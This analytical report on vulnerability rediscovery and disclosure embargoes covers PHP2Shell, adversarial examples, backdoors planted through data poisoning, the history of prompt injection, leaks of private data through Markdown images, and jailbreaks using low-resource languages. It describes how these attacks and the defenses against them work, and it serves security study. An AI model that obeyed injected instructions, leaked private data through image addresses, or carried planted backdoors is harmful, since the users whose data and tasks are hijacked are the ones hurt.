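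Hints also create a separate risk for anyone keeping a flaw secret, because someone who knows about it may let slip a clue that helps others find it. This becomes more likely as an embargo includes more people. Identifiers for the PHP flaws leaked on October 20, so the project announced that it would release the fix a day early. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video of a working attack. The next morning Chainguard, which had received the fix in confidence as a distributor, shipped it more than six hours before the planned release.

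Lorenc said attacks had already begun. The PHP Foundation called the early release a unilateral break of the embargo and said its team had found no working public exploit. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to October 17, four days before the patches. The dates alone don't show whether those attackers found the flaw themselves or learned of it from someone inside the embargo.

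### Times to fix and times to attack

If secrecy now fails much sooner, more attacks should begin before a flaw becomes public. Lbath and colleagues looked for such changes in a decade of public records.

| Measure | Earlier years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public records of new flaws, January to October | 39,638 (2025) | 89,749 |
| Distinct finders credited, January to October | 3,987 (2025) | 10,326 |
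| Median days from report to fix, Zero Day Initiative | 96–119 in every year since 2016 | Within the same range |
| Median days from outside report to fix, Chrome | 44 (2025) | 36–45 |
| Median days from public record to listing as attacked | 2–5 in every year since 2022 | Within the same range |
| Share listed on or before the day of the record | 24–30% in every year since 2022 | Within the same range |
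| Median days from record to first public exploit code | 1–2 (2020–2025) | 5 |

The number of known flaws and the number of people finding them more than doubled, but Lbath and colleagues wrote that the times to fix and to attack flaws had "not shifted noticeably". At the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure program that gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw, the median time to fix was 148 days in the latest quarter. That is the longest in the series, but it rests on only 28 fixed cases. The attack figures come from a catalogue kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which lists a flaw once there is reliable evidence of an attack.

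The most relevant figure for rediscovery is the share of flaws listed in the catalogue on or before the day their public record appeared. That share should have risen if criminals had begun to find many embargoed flaws independently. This test is indirect, though. The 2026 data stop with flaws published in mid-July, three months before the PHP attacks, and the catalogue can include only detected attacks. The share would also stay level if early and late attacks increased at the same rate.

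The security company Mandiant found that the average time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average. AI may have contributed to the most recent part of that decline, but the fall to five days came before language models were finding new flaws in real software.

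Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat figures. Defenders may have handled more findings without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways that show up in the catalogues. The second explanation would fit with duplicates being common among bug hunters while those who might misuse a flaw have not yet caught up.

### Whether embargoes are still worth keeping

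Several maintainers moved toward treating flaws found with language models as public without waiting for evidence about attackers. In late April, Jeremy Stanley wrote on an open-source security mailing list that he was tempted to assume any such flaw is "trivially discoverable by others" and to stop handling these flaws under embargo. On May 20, Coopersmith (2026) replied in the same thread, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that other maintainers seemed to agree, and linked to the Linux kernel's documentation on security bugs and a presentation about three widely used internet name servers. Kernel maintainers now ask people to treat a bug found with a language model as already public, according to Lbath and colleagues.

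Tarreau argued in the thread that embargoes "now play against security", because users remain exposed during the embargo to anyone who happens to find the same problem. Allard (2026) answered that this had always been true and that embargoes had never been a good idea. On this view, faster rediscovery strengthens the case against embargoes, but the case doesn't depend on it.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, makes the fullest case against confidentiality in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). According to Valsorda, maintainers used to owe security researchers a quick response because researchers offered two scarce things: insight into a flaw and silence while the maintainers fixed it. Valsorda argues that language models are now as good as almost any researcher and that maintainers and attackers can both run them, but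 concedes in a footnote that open models may lag by one to three months. Attackers therefore don't need to read a published report, since "they can ask their own LLM". The bottleneck for everyone is working out which of a model's many findings are real.

That last observation weakens the argument, because if attackers also struggle to sort real flaws from false ones, a published report saves them that work by identifying a confirmed one. An attacker who could find a flaw may not have done so yet, and may be working through thousands of other candidates. Valsorda's reasoning is more convincing for flaws that a model picks out clearly on the first attempt than for those that take weeks to confirm.

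Red Hat, a company that sells and supports Linux, argues for temporarily keeping security flaws secret in *Understanding security embargoes at Red Hat*. An embargo gives vendors time to develop, test and package a fix, and to coordinate with others who need it. If someone publishes a severe flaw before a patch exists, attackers can exploit it while users have no defense. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, on Red Hat's blog, Fox (2026) adds that the speed of AI "cannot trump" the need for a process that depends on people and trust.

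PHP2Shell supports parts of both arguments. Some attackers were trying to use the flaw while it was under embargo, so secrecy had not protected everyone. But according to Arghire, mass attacks did not begin until shortly after the patches came out, which suggests most attackers had not known about the flaw before then.

Anthropic has responded by shortening its embargoes. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, vendors will have 30 days to fix the most serious and 45 days to fix the rest, instead of 90 days for all. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details. It argues that a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another", so a flaw can no longer be expected to stay private for months. The limit for flaws already under attack remains seven days, and the company will agree on longer timelines for software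 that is hard to update.

Older data suggest that cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 would prevent only about 30% of the rediscoveries made within 90 days, even if every fix was ready on time. In Harvard's figures, nearly three quarters of the Chrome rediscoveries made within three months came in the first month, as did 69% of those in Android. The estimate assumes that duplicates from AI tools arrive equally early. The old records probably exaggerate the early share, because they miss most rediscoveries that happen after a patch.

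Many fixes will not be ready on time unless maintainers work much faster. Chrome's team fixes reports that credit an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days, so 30 days is realistic for a well-staffed project. But Lbath and colleagues report that by early November, maintainers had fixed only 165 of the 3,216 flaws Anthropic had reported to them directly. Anthropic plans to include patches with its reports where it can, which may help.

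The first known attacks came 67 days after Calif's first report, and the PHP developers released their fix on day 71. A 30-day deadline would have protected users from those attacks only if the developers had repaired the engine in every supported version in less than half the time they took.

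## Adversarial examples and backdoors in image classifiers, 2013 to 2018

Researchers can count duplicate reports of browser flaws in databases kept by Google and Mozilla. Nobody keeps such a database for attacks on machine learning, so researchers have to compare dated papers to learn how often these attacks are rediscovered. Two early discoveries about image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, are good test cases because several groups published each one within a few months.

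### Two papers in 2013

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posted in December 2013. Three months earlier, Biggio, Corona and colleagues had presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* at a European conference. They didn't put a copy on arXiv until August 2017, so a reader going by preprint dates would think their paper came more than three years after the other one.

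Biggio and colleagues, who worked on security, mainly attacked classifiers that tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords. They tested support vector machines (SVMs), a standard type of classifier at the time, and small neural networks with one hidden layer. Adding as few as five to ten keywords nearly always got a malicious file past the simplest SVM. As a visual demonstration, they also altered a handwritten 3 until an SVM classified it as a 7.

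Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what large networks had learned. For every network and picture they tried, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong answer. They had assumed that a change this small wouldn't alter a good network's answer. AlexNet, a leading image network from 2012, labeled a series of altered pictures "ostrich".

Some altered images also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Networks trained on entirely different images misclassified 5 to 8% of altered handwritten digits, compared with 2 to 3% of digits with random noise of similar size. Larger alterations raised the error rate to between 22% and 50%.

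The two groups had set themselves nearly the same mathematical problem:

Biggio and colleagues: minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Szegedy and colleagues: minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x₀ + r) = l

In the first line, x₀ is the original file, x is the altered file, g is the classifier's score for "malicious", and d_max is the limit on how far x may be from x₀. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the file that the classifier most confidently gets wrong. In the second line, r is the change to the picture and l is the wrong label the attacker has chosen. The attacker looks for the smallest r that makes the classifier output l.

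Both groups solved the problem using the classifier's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard optimization method. Biggio and colleagues had listed L-BFGS as an alternative to their own simpler procedure, so it seems fair to count the two methods as one technique.

The Biggio and Szegedy groups drew different conclusions. In the Biggio group's PDF tests, neural networks at first looked much more robust than SVMs, and the attack worked well on the networks only after the group added a term that made malicious files resemble harmless ones. A reader of that paper alone could have concluded that neural networks were relatively safe. Szegedy and colleagues showed that large networks failed on changes people could hardly see, but they presented this as a scientific puzzle about "blind spots" and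 didn't discuss attackers.

### Who was first

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, traces the field to a 2004 paper on spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek's work in 2005. Many papers treat Szegedy and colleagues' later work as the start of the field, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception.

For example, a spam filter might add three points for the word "prize", subtract two each for "meeting" and "agenda", and block any message that scores above zero. A message containing "prize" scores three and is blocked. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda", the score falls to minus one and the message gets through, though a human reader still sees the offer of a prize.

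This filter is linear, so each word always counts for the same amount. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one change depends on the rest of the input, so an attacker has to recompute the gradient at each step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy later made the two cases look more alike by arguing, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave in a largely linear way.

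Biggio and Roli have a stake in the dispute because they co-wrote the September 2013 paper, but they don't accuse anyone of copying. They call the two 2013 results a "parallel discovery" that started from different premises. Szegedy and colleagues' short reference list is consistent with this, since it includes no work on evading spam filters or malware detectors. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who were not part of the dispute, write in *BadNets* (2017) that attacks on machine learning began with spam filters and that Szegedy and colleagues first noticed adversarial examples in deep learning.

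How many times people discovered adversarial examples therefore depends on how specific the comparison is. The bottom row compares specific results rather than exact altered images, because two teams are unlikely to publish the same one.

| Level | What has to match | First finder | Next independent finder | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | A small deliberate change makes a trained classifier err | Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013, if nobody else came sooner | At most about nine years |
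| Technique | Using the gradient to find the change in a nonlinear classifier | Biggio and colleagues, September 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 | Three months |
| Specific result | Barely visible changes fool large image networks | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 | None on record | Unknown |

Biggio and colleagues built on the spam papers and cited them, so they don't count as independent finders of the class. The bottom row has no second finder, but that is only weak evidence that the result was hard to reach, because researchers who come second often drop their work.

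Biggio and Roli also say that deep-learning researchers later rediscovered other methods that security researchers had already published, such as building an attack on a substitute model and then using it against the real target. If so, even the researchers most interested in these attacks had missed the published work. Their main evidence is that the later papers resemble the earlier ones, but the later researchers may have read the earlier papers.

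### Four backdoor papers in 2017

An adversarial example exploits a mistake in an honestly trained model, whereas a backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants. A model with a backdoor works normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose.

Gu and colleagues posted *BadNets* in August 2017. Their attacker either trains a model for a customer or publishes a pretrained model for others to download. They backdoored a classifier of US road signs so that it classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a trigger. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the classifier made the same mistake on a photograph of it.

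In October, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), at the University of Maryland, described a similar attack in *Neural Trojans*, with the seller of a trained network as the attacker. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), at Berkeley, followed in December with *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Their attacker needs only to add a few mislabeled pictures to the training data, without seeing the model or the rest of the data. About 50 pictures among some 600,000 were enough to make a face-recognition system mistake most people wearing a certain pair of glasses for someone else.

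Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017), mainly at Purdue University, released *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* as a technical report dated only by year, so its place in the sequence is unclear. They presented a revised version at a security conference in February 2018. In their attack, the attacker downloads a trained model, adds a backdoor without the original training data, and publishes the altered copy.

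| Paper | Attacker | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | A training service, or the publisher of a model | The whole training process |
| Liu, Xie and Srivastava | A company that sells trained networks | The whole training process |
| Chen and colleagues | An insider or intruder on the data team | A few training pictures |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues | Someone who republishes another party's model | The finished model, but not its training data |

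The attack by Gu and colleagues overlaps most with the Purdue team's in its victim, who downloads a backdoored model from a public collection. Both teams also ran the same follow-up test, in which a user retrains part of the model for a new task. After Gu and colleagues retrained their US sign classifier on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the trigger. After the Purdue team retrained an age-estimation model to recognize gender, the corresponding figures were 76.2% and 56.0%.

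In technique, though, Gu and colleagues are closer to Chen and colleagues. Both teams added pictures with a trigger and a false label to the training data. The Purdue team had no training data, so they designed a trigger to suit the model they had downloaded, then retrained the model on artificial data. Chen and colleagues therefore found the same technique as Gu and colleagues at most four months later, while the Purdue attack belongs only to the same class.

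Even the two closest attacks call for different precautions. A company that trains its own models is not exposed to a malicious outside training service, but it is still exposed to the insider in Chen and colleagues' attack. The attacks also used different amounts of poisoned data. Gu and colleagues reported that their attack on a digit classifier still worked when only 10% of the training images carried a backdoor, whereas Chen and colleagues used 50 pictures in 600,000, or less than 0.01%.

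Chen and colleagues call the other three papers "concurrent and independent" and say that all of them rest on stronger assumptions than their own. This is the only explicit statement about independence in the group. *BadNets* had been public for almost four months by then, so the only evidence that Chen and colleagues had their idea before reading it is their word. They also present backdoor attacks as a new type of attack, although they cite *BadNets*.

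Gu and colleagues cite none of the other three, even in a version revised in March 2019. The Purdue team cite neither *BadNets* nor Chen and colleagues. Their conference version does cite a 2013 paper by Geigel, "Neural network trojan", which the introduction to their first report does not mention. Geigel had hidden malicious commands in a network by interfering with its training. This class of attack was therefore at least four years old when the 2017 papers appeared.

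Credit for the discovery has been confusing ever since. *A Survey on Neural Trojans*, a later review from the University of Maryland, attributes it to "Liu et al." in 2017, which fits both the Maryland paper and the Purdue one.

### Why these discoveries came when they did

The two 2013 groups were responding to different events. Biggio and Roli recall reading a study by Šrndić and Laskov, whose PDF malware detector had let through only 0.025% of malicious files under the toughest attack they could devise. Šrndić and Laskov credited the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli wondered how well an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers would work, and Šrndić and Laskov co-authored the paper that answered the question. Szegedy and colleagues were studying networks that had only recently become good at recognizing objects, about a year after AlexNet appeared.

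The ingredients of the gradient attack had been available for much longer. Biggio and colleagues took their inspiration from a method that Golland published in 2002, and the spam papers had supplied a motive by 2004. It still took nine years for anyone to publish the attack, and then only three months for a second group to do so. If one discovery in nine years reflected a constant hazard rate, the chance of another within three months would be

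1 − exp(−0.25/9) ≈ 2.7%

The chance of someone discovering the attack in a given year had probably risen by 2013, as more people studied nonlinear classifiers and neural networks. But this is a single pair of papers, and people remember it partly because the dates are so close. The nine-year wait is also a reason not to assume that somebody will soon find an attack just because all its parts are public.

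The backdoor papers have a clearer common trigger, although it was gradual. Training large networks had become expensive, so people rented computers or reused models that others had trained. Gu and colleagues note that shortly before a major conference deadline in 2017, the price of one Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached its maximum of $144 an hour. Liu, Ma and colleagues mention in their conference slides a Mozilla speech-recognition model with more than 16,000 downloads in two months. Both teams point to the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection of free models. Chen and colleagues were instead concerned because companies were starting to use face recognition for office doors, boarding passes and banking apps.

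### Whether deployed systems were at risk

Spam filters were already in everyday use when the first papers on evading them appeared, and spammers did not need academic research to evade them. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images, and once filters could read the text in images, spammers added random noise to the images.

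The 2013 papers posed a less immediate risk. Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF classifiers they had trained themselves with a published research method. But they got almost the same results with a substitute trained on only 100 files, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily have needed a copy of the target. Szegedy and colleagues attacked research networks whose inner workings they could inspect, and named no product that depended on them. More products later came to depend on such networks, and researchers eventually used altered images against chat models too.

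By 2017 many more systems used neural networks, but the backdoor teams also experimented on their own copies of models. They reported no malicious backdoor in use, although attackers had already corrupted a deployed system by feeding it bad data. Microsoft shut down its Twitter chatbot Tay after 16 hours because users had taught it to post racist remarks. Chen and colleagues could point to real face-recognition systems worth attacking, but they didn't test whether an insider could add pictures to the training data of one.

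The most concrete weakness was in how people shared models. Gu and colleagues found that anyone could edit the Caffe Model Zoo's wiki to add a model or redirect a link. The collection had 39 models, and 22 of the pages it linked to gave no checksum, a code that lets users confirm a file is unaltered. One popular model didn't match its published checksum, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspected an innocent mistake, but users would probably not have noticed a tampered model either.

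Liu, Ma and colleagues warned that some of their altered models scored better than the originals on public data, which could tempt people to use them. For security and ethical reasons, they did not upload those models to the site that hosted the originals, but they published the method.

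## Prompt injection: reported privately in May 2022, public in September

Prompt injection gives better evidence than papers on image classifiers of how long others take to find an attack when the first team keeps quiet. The dates of those papers show only when each team published. In May 2022 Preamble, a small AI security company, found that text from a user could override a developer's instructions to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Preamble told OpenAI but did not announce the finding publicly. In September somebody else demonstrated the same attack on Twitter.

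### The sequence in 2022

Developers who built products on GPT-3 typically appended the customer's text to their own instruction, such as a request to translate, so the model received both as one piece of text.

Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reports that the company first emailed OpenAI on May 3 and received confirmation within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and, on May 19, suggested ways to reduce the risk.

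| Date in 2022 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| May 3 | Preamble reports the attack to OpenAI | 0 |
| May 13 | A Twitter user asks publicly whether such an attack is possible | 10 |
| September 5 | Branch and colleagues post a preprint | 125 |
| September 11 | Riley Goodside posts working examples on Twitter | 131 |
| September 12 | Willison calls the attack "prompt injection" | 132 |
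| September 22 | Preamble releases its report to OpenAI | 142 |
| November 17 | Perez and Ribeiro post a paper on the attack | 198 |

In the preprint *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 a classification task, then told it to ignore the task and choose a wrong label. In their example, GPT-3 favored the wrong label over the right one by nearly 14%. Hezekiah Branch, at Tufts University, ran the experiments, seven co-authors from Preamble supplied the idea, and the company funded the work.

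Goodside, a data researcher, asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence containing an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The AI Incident Database dates Goodside's tweet September 12, but Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, wrote on the 12th that it had appeared "yesterday". Time zones probably explain the difference. Willison named the attack prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data.

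In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied how to hijack GPT-3's task or make it reveal its instructions. The attack had already been widely discussed for two months, so their paper is follow-up work, not a rediscovery.

### Ten days or 131

A Twitter user called @himbodhisattva used the name before Willison did, asking on May 13 whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, "like, a prompt-injection attack". The user also outlined a method, which was to convince the model that it had finished its task and then ask it to repeat its original instruction. Willison later republished the tweet.

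The lag depends on what counts as rediscovery. Ten days after Preamble's private report, a tweet raised the idea that a user's text could take over from the developer's, but only as a question, and nothing in it shows that its author had tried the attack. The first working demonstration by anyone else of Preamble's technique, telling the model to disregard earlier instructions, appeared 131 days after the report.

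If Goodside worked independently, the attack was rediscovered within at most 131 days, since others may have found it sooner and said nothing. One interval is too little data to estimate a hazard rate.

Goodside probably discovered prompt injection independently, but this is unproven. The preprint, which contained the whole method, had been online for six days. But its title doesn't mention instructions, and its abstract refers only to "a major security vulnerability" in GPT-3, so someone skimming new papers could easily have missed it. Willison's post credits a commenter on the forum Hacker News, not Goodside, with pointing out the preprint. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) puts the preprint first and the tweets second without connecting them. Neither account reports what Goodside had read. Ozment counted duplicates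 at Microsoft only when a finder confirmed working alone, so he would have excluded this case.

The similar wording of the two attacks is not much evidence of copying, because people who experiment until something works tend to end up with similar sentences. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), Jose Selvi of the security firm NCC Group tried six variants of Goodside's input on the same version of GPT-3, and only four worked. Selvi noted that those four all contained the word "translate", which tied them to the developer's instruction.

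### How far to trust Preamble's dates

Preamble is the main source for the claim that it discovered prompt injection first, and it has a commercial interest in that claim. It sells products that protect AI systems, and in 2022 it filed for patents on defenses against this attack. Its chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, claims in *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* (2026) that the company has worked on the problem "longer than anyone in the world".

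Outside support for the May date is weak. Selvi credits Jon Cefalu of Preamble with the first report, but cites Preamble's page, which in turn recommends Selvi's article as the definitive guide. The preprint is better evidence, because arXiv dates it to September 5 and Branch and colleagues mention in it that they had reported the flaw to OpenAI. This shows that Preamble had the attack before Goodside's posts, but only the emails that the company published place the discovery in May.

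McHugh also describes a shared trigger, OpenAI's January 2022 release of its InstructGPT models, which it had trained to follow instructions. Earlier models continued whatever text they received, so in McHugh's view there was nothing to override. That would put the first discovery three to four months after the release.

Selvi's experiments suggest that the weakness was older. Some developers prompted GPT-3 with worked examples instead of instructions, and Selvi could change the model's task by putting different examples in the user's text. Anyone could have tried this once GPT-3 became available in 2020. This class of attack may therefore have gone unreported for about two years before two people raised it in the same fortnight.

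### What the silence achieved

OpenAI may have worked on a fix internally during the embargo, but none was visible from outside, and customers' products remained open to the attack. Goodside's examples worked in September on the model that Preamble had reported as vulnerable in May, and Selvi's still worked in December, seven months after the report.

Developers probably could not have fixed prompt injection in the four months between the private report and publication, or even in four years. Programmers stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, and Willison hoped for the same separation in language models. OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for instructions and input, but text in the input field could still take over the model. By April 2023 Willison thought a real separation "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design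 of language models. A month later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a remark quoted by Willison that stopping every prompt injection would take "a whole new paradigm".

Preamble had proposed marking each token as trusted or untrusted, but outsiders couldn't test the idea while the report was secret. People began testing defenses immediately after Goodside's tweets. Goodside suggested putting the user's text inside a quoted format, and the programmer Brian Mastenbrook soon got around it. Others proposed using a second model to detect attacks, and Marco Buono fooled one with a sentence addressed to the detector. Within days, developers learned which obvious defenses failed, although these exchanges didn't produce one that worked.

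Publicity also brought attacks. On September 15, three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup called Remoteli.io launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Hundreds of people made it post nonsense and threats, and it shut down. Publication had evidently not warned every developer either.

Prompt injection could do little harm in 2022, whether it was kept secret or published. GPT-3 products had no access to private files, and Willison told Ars Technica that when only the user sees the output, the worst outcome is an embarrassing screenshot. McHugh agrees that the attack "did not pose a critical threat" to customers in 2022, though Preamble had kept its methods secret because it considered them so simple and effective. The four months between the private report and publication are therefore not evidence of how much secrecy helps when an attack is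 dangerous from the day someone finds it.

### Defenses in late 2026

Prompt injection has become more dangerous, because models now read email, run code and send messages. The best models have also become much harder to fool. In a contest that Willison described in June 2026, about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails trying to make an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reveal a secret, and none succeeded.

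Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code, its programming agent, in "auto mode", in which a separate model checks each action before the agent takes it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But they covered only 72 scenarios, and if attempts at the same scenario tend to fail together, the upper limit is closer to 4%. An attacker can also try many times.

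Weeks later the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to bypass auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. The attack compromised the user's computer by getting the agent to run a malicious file, without giving the agent any instructions. Willison therefore accepted a reader's objection that this was not strictly prompt injection.

Models still cannot reliably tell where a piece of text came from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in 2026 that models judge who is speaking partly from the style of the text, even when labels mark which parts are the user's. When they rewrote the attacks in their dataset to sound less like the model's own reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They expect defenders to keep blocking one attack after another until models can identify the source of text reliably.

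Microsoft had a longer embargo than OpenAI but was no more successful at removing the weakness. Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant copy them into new documents. After 144 days, Microsoft still had no fix that covered every version of the attack.

Some vendors now limit what a model can do after a prompt injection succeeds. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests so that ChatGPT has fewer ways to send private data to an attacker, but ChatGPT can still read and follow injected text. Willison prefers this kind of protection because it doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

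### The same leak in one product after another

Such restrictions are meant to prevent a way of leaking data that dates from early 2023. Many chatbots format their answers in Markdown, a notation that can include images. When an answer contains an image, the user's browser automatically requests it from whatever address the model wrote. An attacker who has injected instructions can get the model to write an address on the attacker's server that contains private text, and the browser's request then delivers that text to the attacker.

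The first two discoveries of this leak were apparently independent. The software engineer Roman Samoilenko found it in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's public release. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, Rehberger credits Samoilenko and recalls running across it "independently a few days later in early April". SecurityWeek also describes the two finds as independent.

The dates are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Rehberger reported the same flaw in Microsoft's Bing Chat on April 8, according to *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Six days later, Willison (2023) drew attention to Samoilenko's find in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, though Samoilenko's own write-up may have been online earlier.

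Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* lists 14 products in which the leak later turned up, between April 2023 and February 2025, including Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude app for iPhones. A few cases have dates for both the report and the fix.

| Product | Finder | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Samoilenko, then Rehberger | April 2023 | December 2023, partly |
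| Bing Chat | Rehberger | April 8, 2023 | June 15, 2023 |
| Azure AI Playground | Rehberger | July 24, 2023 | September 13, 2023 |
| Writer.com | Greshake and PromptArmor | November 29, 2023 | By December 18, 2023 |
| Google NotebookLM | Rehberger | December 2023 | April 18, 2024 |

These later cases are recurrences of a known flaw rather than rediscoveries of it. Rehberger, who found several of them, already knew what to look for, and other researchers could read his posts or Samoilenko's. By 2024 Willison was calling it "the same vulnerability we see time and time again" in *GitHub Copilot Chat*. In August 2025 Rehberger published a prompt injection report on an AI tool nearly every day, and counting those reports as independent finds would add about thirty rediscoveries by one person who already knew the flaw.

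Each product nevertheless had its own flaw in its own code for displaying answers. Microsoft's repair of Bing Chat did not fix ChatGPT. Even OpenAI's repair of the ChatGPT website left the iPhone app exposed, as Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reported. The series therefore measures how often developers repeat a publicly described mistake, not how often attackers would find an unpublished one.

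Unlike prompt injection itself, this leak has a standard remedy, which is to block images from addresses the vendor doesn't trust. But some vendors have trusted addresses that attackers could use. Google allowed images only from its own domains, but one of those domains let anybody run a script that collected data. Willison recounts that Salesforce's list of trusted addresses included an expired domain, which researchers at Noma Security registered.

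In May 2026, researchers at Permiso Security found a flaw in ChatGPT closely related to the one Samoilenko had discovered more than three years earlier. According to The Hacker News (2026), when ChatGPT summarized a web page, it loaded images from addresses on that page and displayed the page's links as clickable links in its answer.

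## Translation, fine-tuning and image attacks on chat models, 2023

Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI more than four months before anyone else demonstrated it publicly. Teams attacking chat models in 2023 had much shorter leads. Between June and November, several groups posted preprints of similar attacks within days or weeks of one another. Some translated harmful requests into other languages, some used a small amount of fine-tuning, and some altered images given to a model.

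### Harmful requests in other languages

Chat models learn many languages from text in their first stage of training. Developers then train them to refuse harmful requests, and in 2023 they did this mostly in English. A model could therefore understand a harmful request in Zulu without having learned to refuse it. The problem tends to be worst in low-resource languages, which have little training text.

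In October 2023, three teams reported that chat models were more likely to give harmful answers to requests in some languages other than English. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, compared four models in ten widely spoken languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful English requests with Google Translate, then translated GPT-4's answers back into English. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate their requests into nine languages.

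| | Wang and colleagues | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First posted, 2023 (UTC) | October 2, 05:23 | October 3, about 21:30 | October 10, 09:44 |
| Test items per language | 2,800 | 520 | 315 |
| Unsafe answers in English | 1.0% (ChatGPT) | 1.0% (GPT-4) | 0.6% (ChatGPT), 1.0% (GPT-4) |
| Unsafe answers in other languages | 15.9% on average | 79% if the attacker may try four rare languages | 10.2% and 6.0% on average |
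| Told the vendor first | Not mentioned | Yes, OpenAI | Not mentioned |

The 79% looks far worse than the other results, mainly because of the languages Yong and colleagues chose and how they counted successes. Their attacker could try Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, and succeeded if any of the four worked. Zulu alone worked 53% of the time. Yong's and Deng's teams both tried five other languages on the same version of GPT-4, with average success rates of 6.1% and 5.5%. For Bengali, the rates were 13.3% and 12.7%, even though they used different sets of requests.

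All three teams found the same weakness, so their attacks belong to the same class. Yong's and Deng's also share a technique, since both teams describe an attacker who uses a translation service and switches languages until one works. Wang and colleagues were more concerned about ordinary people who get less protection in their own language. They picked widely spoken languages, so their paper would not have led a reader straight to Zulu. Only Yong and colleagues showed that translation alone could defeat GPT-4's refusals on most requests.

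The amount of work behind the papers is good evidence that none of the teams copied another. Deng's preprint came six and a half days after Yong's, which was too little time for native speakers to translate 315 requests into nine languages and for others to check samples. For some of its tests, Deng's team also used the jailbreak prompt that was most popular on a website as of September 1. Yong's team looked up the same prompt on September 12, almost three weeks before Wang and colleagues posted anything. Wang's team had spent $3,000 on professional proofreading of its translations.

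The three teams had a common source, an August 2023 paper about getting past GPT-4's refusals with ciphers. Five of the seven people who wrote *All Languages Matter* had also worked on that paper, and the other two teams cite it. The teams still count as independent because the new step was to use ordinary human languages.

In a revised version of their paper, Yong and colleagues say the other two papers appeared shortly after theirs, although Wang and colleagues' paper had appeared about 40 hours earlier. Deng and colleagues describe their test set as the first multilingual jailbreak dataset and cite neither of the other papers. In August 2024, Wang and colleagues still called theirs the first multilingual safety benchmark and cited neither of the others. A count of rediscoveries based on the label "concurrent work" would have missed most of this overlap.

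Yong and colleagues defended publishing the full attack by arguing that bad actors "will ultimately discover it", because earlier research had described the general weakness and translation services were easy to use. The prediction held for researchers, since two other teams were already working on the same weakness, but the papers don't show whether any criminals were. Publication probably gave criminals little help, because a ready-made prompt that was already available worked on 56% of Yong's requests in plain English, and GPT-4's answers to it were more detailed than its answers to the translated requests.

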